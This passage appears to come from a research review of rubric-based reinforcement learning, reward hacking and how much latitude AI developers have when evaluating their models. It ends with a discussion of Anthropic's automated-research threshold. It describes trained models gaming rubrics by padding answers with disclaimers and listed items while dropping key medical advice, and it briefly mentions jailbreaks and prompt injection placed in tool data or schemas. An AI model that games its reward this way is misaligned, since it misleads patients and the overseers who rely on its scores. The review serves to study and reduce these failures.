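| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

After training, the model's responses were more complete but worse in every other respect, though safety fell only slightly. Using a stronger judge during training made the declines smaller but did not eliminate them. In medicine, the overall rating, as rated by GPT-5.4, fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

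The judgments "without the rubric" still used a standard. The prompt defined the first five qualities in the table and included an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. In effect, Mahmoud and colleagues compared a detailed rubric for each question with a short, general rubric that penalised padding. The two disagreed, but the general rubric isn't automatically the better guide to quality.

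The drop in factual correctness also depends partly on how the prompt defined correctness. The scale counted errors, so an answer with one or two minor errors scored 5 and one with three or four scored 3. The trained model's answers were about 5,800 characters long, nearly three times the original model's 2,100. At an error rate of 10%, an answer with 10 claims contains one error and an answer with 30 claims contains three. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers meeting more of the criteria that reward inclusion contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. The trained model seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. The extra errors could still harm a patient who acts on one of them.

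*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) avoids some of these problems by using criteria written by physicians as the second standard. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics three times with different random seeds. Its average score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physician criteria, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers on both sets, so the difference comes from what the criteria measure.

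In one of the paper's examples, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long answer. Length is only part of the explanation. Halving the maximum length during training made answers 42% shorter, but the score on the physician criteria was still only 27.1.

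### Why clear criteria invite padding

Most rubrics reward a model for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight depended on the presence of something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a style of writing. Only 8.6% depended on the absence of errors or other faults. The table shows what share of each kind the panel considered met before and after training with the strong judge.

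| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
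| Is verifiably correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The disclaimer criteria improved most, and they are also among the easiest to understand. Anyone can see whether an answer advises the user to consult a doctor, and a model can add that advice to almost any medical answer without knowing anything about the case. The judge is right to give credit each time, because the model has literally met a clear criterion, though that criterion was probably meant to protect patients who needed a doctor.

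The strong judge's run offers little evidence that the model exploited looser criteria more than specific ones. In the table, "mentions a topic" gained 23 points and "makes a specific statement" gained 13, but the topic criteria started higher, and both kinds grew by a similar proportion, 67% and 60%.

The way the rubric assigns points explains the padding, even if none of the criteria are vague. Suppose an extra sentence has a 20% chance of meeting a criterion worth 5 points out of 100, so it adds 1 point on average. If it also has a 10% chance of containing an error, and the only criterion about errors, "contains no false statements", is worth 4 points, the expected loss is 0.4 points. Adding the sentence therefore raises the expected score by 0.6 points. Once the answer contains one error, it has already lost those 4 points, so more errors don't lower the score further.

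*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested these incentives by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while just rephrasing an answer raised it by about 1 point. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed the reward by only 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. A model could therefore leave out the main recommendation, name one extra item and still score much higher. The judge gave no credit for naming only the general topic, but it did reward specific details that were useless.

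*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disagrees with Mahmoud and colleagues about the cause. They suspect that the rubrics include too little about what to avoid, while the paper attributes the problem to adding up separate marks, which lets a model make up for a missed emergency with several easy points. Changing only how the marks were combined recovered about a third of the loss on the physician criteria, so addition seems to be part of the cause. Missing penalties could still explain much of the remaining loss.

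Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence for their explanation is correlational. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer, while those that met more absence criteria did not. The HealthBench results also fit the explanation. About 22.5% of the benchmark's weight depends on the absence of faults, and the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on its questions. But HealthBench differs from the other rubrics in many ways, and the model had not trained on it. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. Penalising wrong content more than missing content during training raised a model's score on a hard version of HealthBench from 32.71 to 36.40.

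Both that experiment and Mahmoud and colleagues' used one training run per setting, so chance differences between runs could have affected the size of their results. The decline in medicine looks fairly secure because it appeared in all three runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, but it doesn't extend to every subject. When judges in that paper compared answers without a rubric, they almost always preferred the trained model's writing to the original's, and in science the two judges reached opposite conclusions.

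## Which changes to a rubric reduce reward hacking?

Researchers have tried grouping a rubric's criteria, repairing the rubric before training, revising it during training, and hiding parts of it at random. All four produced better answers than ordinary rubric training in at least some tests, but none eliminated reward hacking. Tighter wording doesn't seem to explain most of the improvement.

A change to a rubric can narrow what a criterion means, add something the rubric omitted, or make the rubric harder to anticipate, so that no single trick works every time. Only the first two tighten the rubric, and additions do so without reducing the room for interpretation. Grouping criteria is a fourth kind of change, which affects how the marks add up.

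### Grouping criteria that belong together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes reward hacking to adding up separate marks and proposes a remedy called ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group.

Suppose a rubric for the campus question has four criteria in two groups. Answer C recommends the airport bus but covers everything else. Answer D names only the right bus and its stop.

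| Criterion | Group | Weight | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a bus that goes to campus | Getting there | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Says where to catch the bus | Getting there | 0.3 | met | met |
| Names two travel options | Choosing | 0.2 | met | not met |
| Mentions travel cost | Choosing | 0.2 | met | not met |
| **Score, each criterion added separately** | | | **0.70** | **0.60** |
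| **Score, each group all or nothing** | | | **0.40** | **0.60** |

With separate marks, C wins even though it sends the user to the airport. With groups, C also loses the credit for the bus stop, so D wins. C still earns 0.40 from the other group, because ProRubric adds up the groups in the usual way.

Grouping also changes what a model gains by learning to meet a criterion. If the criteria are independent, the gain from always meeting one instead of never meeting it is:

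gain = weight of the group × probability of meeting all the other criteria in the group

Suppose the model names the right bus 20% of the time and the right stop 90% of the time. Learning the stop is worth 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and learning the bus is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. With separate marks, each would be worth 0.30.

ProRubric also rewrites each group as a paragraph that ends in a failure clause, which fails the group if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. These clauses cover faults that the original rubric omitted. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B in medicine on the two sets of criteria described earlier, averaged over three training runs.

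| Training reward | Physician criteria | HealthBench's question-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate marks | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Separate marks, with critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, not rewritten | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

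The overall score gives the judge more latitude than separate marks, because the judge has to make its own trade-offs, yet it recovered at least as much of the loss as grouping alone. If interpretive latitude were the main cause of reward hacking, the overall score should have made things worse. Strictness doesn't seem essential either, since a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3. None of these rewards gives separate credit for each criterion.

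The failure clauses contributed less than the grouping, and the 2.3-point difference is within the variation between runs. But the clauses did change the incentives. Adding a needless high-risk test to an answer lowered its reward by 5.8 points under ProRubric, but made almost no difference under separate marks.

After training with ProRubric, the model still scored well below its untrained score on the physician criteria. Deleting an answer's most important advice lowered the reward by 2.2 points, and naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 2.2, so a model could still make up for omitting the advice by naming such an item. The trained model's answers averaged about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

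The best result on the physician criteria, 66.3, came from training the same model to imitate a published set of answers instead of using the rubric as a reward. Each answer had the highest rubric score of six candidates. But the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, dropped by 5.1 points.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and scored the final answers, which could have favoured the method. This is probably a small problem, because having another model write the groups changed the score by less than two points. The choice of judge matters more when comparing ProRubric with the untrained model. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric model's answer in about two thirds of the medical pairs that had a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's answer in 80% of them. MedQA, a medical exam with fixed answers,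 doesn't depend on a judge's preference. Ordinary rubric training lowered the model's MedQA score from 65.2 to 62.6, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged at 65.1.

### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer could instead look for weaknesses in a rubric before a model has the chance to exploit them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate this with a system called RubricArmor, which works as follows:

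1. A language model writes a rubric for the question.
2. An attacker writes an answer meant to meet every criterion while failing the task, and states what is wrong with it.
3. The attack succeeds if a grader gives the answer full marks and a quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the flaw is real and serious.
4. A repairer revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the change.

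The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. In the campus example, the attacker might submit the airport bus as its answer, and the repairer might add the criterion "recommends a route that reaches the campus".

RubricArmor both adds missing requirements and narrows existing ones. In one of the paper's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the original rubric checks only the city. In another, a wrong explanation of convergence passes because the criterion doesn't specify what a correct explanation contains. In one test, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66, so much of the repair seems to have come from revising existing criteria.

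Yang, Zhang and colleagues first tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the strongest rival method and 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics. Four of the sets define "better" by objective correctness, so this result doesn't depend entirely on another model's opinion. Accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out the bad answers, which fits the earlier finding that models asked to review a rubric can easily make it worse.

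But no model was trained to exploit the rubrics in that test. In a second test, the researchers trained three small models on 2,000 real user questions, and RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with another model's, Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted win rate was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with unrepaired rubrics and 33.6% after training with RubricArmor.

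GPT-4.1-mini provided the training rewards and GPT-4.1 judged the results, so the two may share weaknesses that the trained models learned to exploit. The researchers didn't track whether the training reward diverged from a stronger judge's scores, and they describe their evidence on reward hacking as indirect. One model served as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a flaw it fails to recognise could remain after every round.

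### Revising the rubric as the model changes

RubricArmor can find only the tricks that its attacker produces. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, drew new criteria from what the model wrote during training. At each step, the current model and an earlier version answered the question. Another model, o3-mini, compared eight pairs of answers, listed differences that the rubric didn't cover, and turned them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, it added about eight criteria to the rubric before the judge scored the answers.

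This method mainly adds criteria the rubric omitted, though a rubric that keeps changing is also harder to anticipate. One new criterion rewarded answers for avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration", faults close to the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in a training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes that every existing criterion belongs in the rubric and that the judge marks it correctly, so it doesn't cover cases where answers receive credit they don't deserve.

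The method's gain on AlpacaEval is much smaller after adjusting for length. Compared with training on fixed human-written rubrics, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%. The length-adjusted win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, and adding the same general criteria to every question raised it almost as much, to 30.3%. On GPQA-Diamond, which needs no LLM judge, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%, or about four more correct answers out of 198.

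Chen and colleagues describe DR Tulu, which adds penalties for exploits as they appear in training. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics alongside the model that answers.

Adding criteria doesn't help if the judge credits content that isn't in the answer. Fan and Yoon designed MetaRubric to address this problem. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the score for that criterion. For example, if a criterion requires asking where a patient lives and the answer never asks, the answer should get 0 for content and therefore 0 for the criterion, even if the judge gives it 0.9 for satisfaction.

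Between stages of training, MetaRubric also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model fails most often, within limits that stop a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one. It rewords ambiguous criteria, for example from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It keeps a new wording only if judges using it agree better with reference judgments on 20 other cases, and if a reviewer confirms that the requirement hasn't changed. During training on HealthBench, it revised 45.2% of the criteria.

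Rewording a criterion narrows what it can mean, and the three scores make it harder for a judge to ignore that meaning. The table compares MetaRubric with ordinary training (GRPO) and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that calculates training updates differently and doesn't adapt the rubric.

| Model and test | Untrained | Ordinary training | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PubMedQA | 52.6 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
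| Qwen3-8B, PubMedQA | 44.2 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard accuracy | 8.8 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench-Hard accuracy | 4.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |

PubMedQA asks yes, no or maybe questions about medical research and uses expert labels, so its scores don't depend on an LLM judge. MetaRubric clearly beat ordinary training on PubMedQA, but Dr. GRPO achieved most of that gain. On HealthBench-Hard, GPT-5.5 judged the answers after GPT-5.4-mini had provided the training rewards, so the two models could again share a weakness. Fan and Yoon ran each setting only once, so the small differences between MetaRubric and Dr. GRPO are hard to interpret.

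They also directly tested whether the improved wording was responsible. They retrained Qwen3-4B from the start with the final rubric, which had clearer criteria and adjusted weights, and made no further changes. It scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary training with the original rubric. The same pattern appeared on a set of questions about dental X-rays. If clearer wording had been the main benefit, retraining with the final rubric should have kept most of the improvement. These were single runs, so the evidence is only suggestive.

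### Hiding some of the criteria

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a rubric harder to anticipate without clarifying it or adding to it. At every training step, the method removed a new random share of each question's criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. All answers to the same question were scored on the same remaining criteria so that their scores were comparable.

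Randomly dropping criteria during training is meant to make a trick that satisfies only one criterion less reliable. Suppose two answers each score 0.4 points above their group's average. The first answer's lead comes from one criterion, and the second's comes from four criteria worth 0.1 each. If training drops each criterion with a probability of 50%, both leads average 0.2. But the first lead is either 0.4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the second has a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward for relying on one criterion is therefore noisier, though the average incentive to use the trick, relative to the other answer, hasn't changed. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this as an intuition rather than an established explanation.

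GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked the model on questions from other benchmarks. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
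| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, even the model trained with 50% dropout ended up far below its peak. A developer who can occasionally check the model with a stronger judge would do better to stop training near the peak, with or without dropout.

The gain in medicine may also be due to chance. Two runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1, against 23.2 without dropout. The gain in science is more convincing because it appeared at all three model sizes and reached 7 points. Dropping too much seems harmful, since the medical score with 60% dropout was 27.7, slightly worse than with the full rubric.

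Many rubrics contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken dropout because when one is dropped, the other keeps rewarding the same trick. Independent 50% dropout removes both criteria in a pair only 25% of the time, compared with 50% if they are dropped together. Dropping near-duplicates together improved the 8-billion-parameter model's score by a further 1.5 points in science and 0.8 in medicine.

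### Gains, costs and shared flaws

The studies used different models, benchmarks and starting rubrics, so the methods can't be ranked by the size of their gains. The extra work each method requires is easier to compare.

| Method | Does it tighten the rubric? | Extra computation | Judge of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRubric | Only through failure clauses | One rewrite per question before training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also wrote the groups |
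| RubricArmor | Yes, by narrowing and adding | Up to seven rounds of attack and repair per question before training | GPT-4.1, from the same developer as the training judge |
| Online elicitation | Yes, by adding | A second set of answers and eight comparisons per question at every step | LLM judges, plus GPQA-Diamond's fixed answers |
| MetaRubric | Yes, by narrowing | Three scores per criterion, plus grading and revision between stages | GPT-5.5, from the same developer as the training judge, plus PubMedQA's expert labels |
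| Rubric Dropout | No | No extra calls to the training judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a different developer |

Some changes that reduce reward hacking also make a model learn more slowly. When ProRubric put all the criteria in one group, about two thirds of the sets of answers received identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. This version protected the physician score as well as the full method did, but scored 1.5 points lower on the question-specific criteria. A penalty for moving too far from the original model restored the physician score only when it almost stopped the model from learning. Dropout had little effect on learning. In medicine, the model scored 97.6% on the full training rubric with 50% dropout and 98.0% without it.

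A judge from another developer is less likely to share the training judge's flaws, but it could still share some of them. As Yang, Guo and colleagues argue, a judge with a constant bias couldn't produce a score that falls while the training judge's score rises, but a judge's bias can change as the answers change. If the stronger judge is too harsh on formulaic answers, for example, its score will fall as the answers become more formulaic, even if their content stays the same. It could also miss a new trick and overstate the benefit of a remedy. To help distinguish these cases, physicians could compare a sample of answers from early and late in training without knowing which were which.

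## Do developers use the freedom that scoring rules leave them?

Developers have much freedom when they test their own models, and on at least one public leaderboard they have used it. Some choices that a benchmark leaves open can change a score by tens of points. But most studies measure how far a score can move, not whether developers move it in their own favour, so there is little evidence of a general pattern of self-serving choices.

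### Finding the answer in the output

Scoring a multiple-choice benchmark leaves room for interpretation even though every question has an official answer, because models tend to write whole paragraphs and a program has to find the chosen answer in them. Suppose the right answer is C and a model writes "C fits best, since B ignores the tax." A program that searches for the phrase "the answer is" finds nothing and marks the reply wrong. A program that takes the last option letter reads B and also marks it wrong, while one that takes the first reads C and marks it right.

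*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three extraction rules to the same outputs, and the score ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found a wider gap on the Primus-Merged test. The score was 0.3% when the output had to match the official answer exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

These gaps exaggerate a developer's freedom, because nobody would defend the lowest scores. A result of 0.3% mostly reflects the program misreading the answers. In another test in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, one way of scoring MMLU gave 21.1%, which is worse than guessing among four options, because it looked for the answer letter at the very start of the reply, where a model in chat format may not put it. The three setups that worked scored between 75.2% and 77.2%, so choosing among defensible methods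 changed the score by only 2 points.

How answers are extracted can still affect rankings. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), a strict matching rule ranked the smallest of three Qwen3 models first and the largest second, which suggests the rule partly measured how neatly the models formatted their answers. But when *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) rescored 16 models on Korean questions with a better extraction program, the rankings hardly changed (correlation 0.99).

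The bigger risk is that a developer compares its own score under a forgiving rule with a rival's score under a strict one. Readers often can't tell when this happens, because developers don't fully disclose their extraction methods. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* suggests that this incomplete disclosure may explain some of the gaps between published scores and the scores other people get when they try to reproduce them.

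### Attempts, prompts and the part under test

Benchmarks also differ in how many attempts count. If a model solves a problem on 30% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 66% chance of solving it at least once in three tries (1 − 0.7³).

In safety tests, extra attempts also multiply the judge's mistakes. Many of these tests use jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a model to break its safety rules, and a tester may count a jailbreak as successful if any of several attempts works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm as

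chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)^K

where f is the probability that the judge wrongly calls a safe reply harmful and K is the number of attempts. With f = 2% and K = 50, the chance is 64%. A model that never gave a harmful reply would seem to fail on nearly two thirds of the requests. The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, and a real judge probably repeats the same mistake on similar replies, which would make false alarms less common than this. Still, a developer who wants a model to look safe has a reason to count one attempt, and a researcher who wants a new attack to look powerful has a reason to count fifty.

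Prompt style also changed scores, by up to 40 points on Athena-ATE, another test in the cybersecurity audit.

A tester also has to choose which part of a system to attack. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested agents, which are models that use software tools. It placed hostile instructions either in the data a tool returned or in the tool's schema, which describes how to use it. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 swapped order between the two safety rankings. About 39 would have swapped if the rankings had been unrelated, so which model was safer in one test barely predicted which was safer in the other. A developer whose model did well in only one test could truthfully report that result and leave out the other.

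### Choosing the judge

Safety tests usually need a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded, and "succeeded" is a loose term. If a model agrees to a harmful request but gives useless instructions, one evaluator could count the attack as a success and another as a failure. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that evaluators define success differently, so identical replies can get different verdicts. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two widely used judges across ten kinds of attack and 25 models. The gap between the judges varied a lot with the model and the attack, so switching judges can change which model looks safer.

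Even a carefully chosen judge can be inaccurate. The industry group MLCommons picked the best of several candidates for its jailbreak benchmark. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the winner passed 16.4% of hazardous replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates:

reported unsafe rate = 0.836 × true unsafe rate + 0.379 × true safe rate

A system that actually gives unsafe replies 10% of the time would have a reported rate of 42.5%, and one that does so 20% of the time would have a reported rate of 47.0%. Because doubling the true rate raises the reported rate by only 4.5 points, MLCommons grades each system against a fixed reference system and warns readers not to treat the raw rates as precise.

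Grading against a reference works only if the judge makes similar mistakes about every system. Suppose two systems both give unsafe replies 10% of the time, but the judge wrongly flags 30% of the first system's safe replies and 45% of the second's. Their reported unsafe rates would be 35% and 49%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that two systems can seem to differ in safety when only the judge's accuracy differs.

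Grading results vary somewhat even when nobody changes the setup. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judge models from Google and Anthropic grade ten models on three benchmarks, and repeated the grading ten times with settings that should have made the results repeatable. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts flipped about 5% of the time, but the changes mostly cancelled out and the same models took the top places in every run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 were less stable, and about half the time two runs of the same judge differed on which models belonged in the top three or top five.

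Switching judges changed the results more than rerunning Gemini did. Gemini and the two Sonnet judges disagreed on the order of 18% to 29% of model pairs on Arena-Hard, though a length limit that cut off some answers affects these figures. Ayyagari also listed 15 comparisons with an expected winner, such as a newer model against an older one. Twelve came out as expected in every Gemini run, but only eight did with every judge. A developer seeking a better rank would therefore gain little by rerunning Gemini and could gain much more by trying several judges. Self-preference, such as GPT-5's on HealthBench, also gives developers a reason to pick a judge from their own model family.

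With Gemini as the judge, four to six of the nine gaps between models ranked next to each other were too small to distinguish from chance, mainly because each benchmark has a limited number of prompts.

### Publishing the best result

The clearest example of developers using their freedom comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Meta tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4.

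In the paper's simulation, privately testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points compared with no private testing. On the Arena's scale, a 50-point lead over an otherwise equal model means winning about 57% of votes against it. In another simulation, a model family that was worse on average overtook a better one by submitting several versions while the better family submitted one.

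Part of this gain can be real, since the versions may differ in quality and a company may release the best one. The rest is luck, and it would shrink if the site collected new votes on the chosen version. Either way, a company that submits only one version is at a disadvantage.

A tighter rubric wouldn't have prevented this. Arena voters have no rubric, but private testing would help companies just as much if voters followed a detailed one, as long as scores still varied between versions. The remedy is to publish every result, or to make companies name the version they will publish before they see its score.

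### Self-interest or ordinary variation?

A gap between a developer's own score and an independent run of the same model is, on its own, weak evidence of bias. The developer and the independent evaluator may have used different extraction rules, prompts or judges without either trying to help anyone.

If developers make self-serving choices, the gaps between their results and independent ones should favour the developers, and should be wider on benchmarks with looser rules. Checking this requires the developer's results and independent ones for both the developer's model and a rival's, under strict and loose rules. The scores in the table are invented.

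| Who ran the test | Loose rules: developer's model | Loose rules: rival's model | Tight rules: developer's model | Tight rules: rival's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 84 | 75 | 79 | 75 |
| Independent group | 78 | 76 | 78 | 75 |
| Difference | +6 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The developer's choices helped its own model by 7 points relative to the rival's under the loose rules, but by only 1 point under the tight rules. Elastic justification predicts this difference when the developer is the grader.

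Expertise could produce the same table. A company knows which prompts suit its own model, and loose rules give it more chances to use that knowledge. Its higher score might be the more accurate one if an outsider tested the model badly. To distinguish expertise from gaming, the independent group could tune the prompts for both models equally carefully. The gap should mostly disappear if it came from expertise.

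In another test, which doesn't need a rival, the independent group could run every defensible combination of settings and see where the published score falls. If there are 20 combinations, a developer who picks one without looking at the results has a 1 in 4 chance of landing among the five highest scores. The chance of doing so on five separate benchmarks is about 1 in 1,000 (0.25⁵). Software engineers might still have good reasons to prefer the settings that score highest, so the developer would also have to show that it chose them before it saw the scores.

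The studies above don't meet this test. They mostly hold the models fixed and show how much changing the rule or judge could matter, without recording what developers chose or when. Private testing on Chatbot Arena comes closest, because companies saw the scores before deciding what to publish. But it doesn't show that the gains were larger where the scoring rules were looser, which is the part of the prediction that concerns rubrics.

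### A threshold judged by the company it binds

Some standards for AI companies don't produce a score. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI systems that automate or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic itself decides whether it has met that threshold.

There are two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second, which is the one in dispute, applies if Anthropic would "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", meaning two years' worth of normal progress in one year. The comparison is with both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.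 Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

This is more precise than most rubrics, but it leaves several decisions to the company.

| Wording | What Anthropic has to decide |
|---|---|
| "observe or expect" | How far ahead to look, and how confident a forecast has to be |
| "double the rate of progress" | Which measure of progress to use, and whether an estimate just under 2 counts |
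| "the rate we'd expect" without AI's help | Which earlier period to use as a baseline |
| "plausible" and "substantially attributable" | How much of the speed-up has to come from AI |

An earlier version was even looser. It described AI compressing two years of progress into one, which Anthropic later acknowledged could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 the company specified that it meant the pace of progress and said this didn't significantly change the policy.

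The choice between those readings matters a great deal. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling overall progress through research alone would require better algorithms to arrive two to three times as fast, because computing power also contributes to progress. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but was giving a personal view. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' work has to speed up by roughly the square of Cotra's figure, or four to nine times. On these assumptions, a company could double its researchers' productivity long before it met the current threshold.

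The dispute began with Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

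METR read the private version and, in November, published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. It calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

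Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, and Anthropic published the one that put it on the safer side of its own line. This looks like elastic justification, but outsiders with access to the private evidence mostly agreed with the company's verdict. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR, as well as at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July. The outsiders objected mainly to how Anthropic had described a close call to the public.

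After 11 weeks of reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR also estimated, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

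The range from 1.1 to 2.9 resembles the weighting intervals that Pan and colleagues calculated for rubrics. Because the range includes the threshold of 2, the benchmark results alone don't determine whether Anthropic has met it. The estimate also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

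Outsiders can't narrow the range much because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. It also explained that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for proof would act too late.

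Anthropic therefore used the loosest part of the wording, "expect", to reach a verdict that gives it more obligations. Its plans for this threshold include logging all critical AI development work, ambitious security research, and risk reports with outside review. If the company had wanted to avoid those obligations, it could have kept saying that it had not yet observed a doubling.

The incentives are unclear, though. Investors may welcome faster progress, and a company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose risks. METR's reports had also just made a denial harder to defend. The word "expect" was already in the policy when Anthropic published its August report. A company whose speed-up was just below 2 and whose models were still improving might well have expected to pass 2 soon. The policy doesn't specify how soon an expected doubling must happen, so Anthropic could have defended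 either answer in August.

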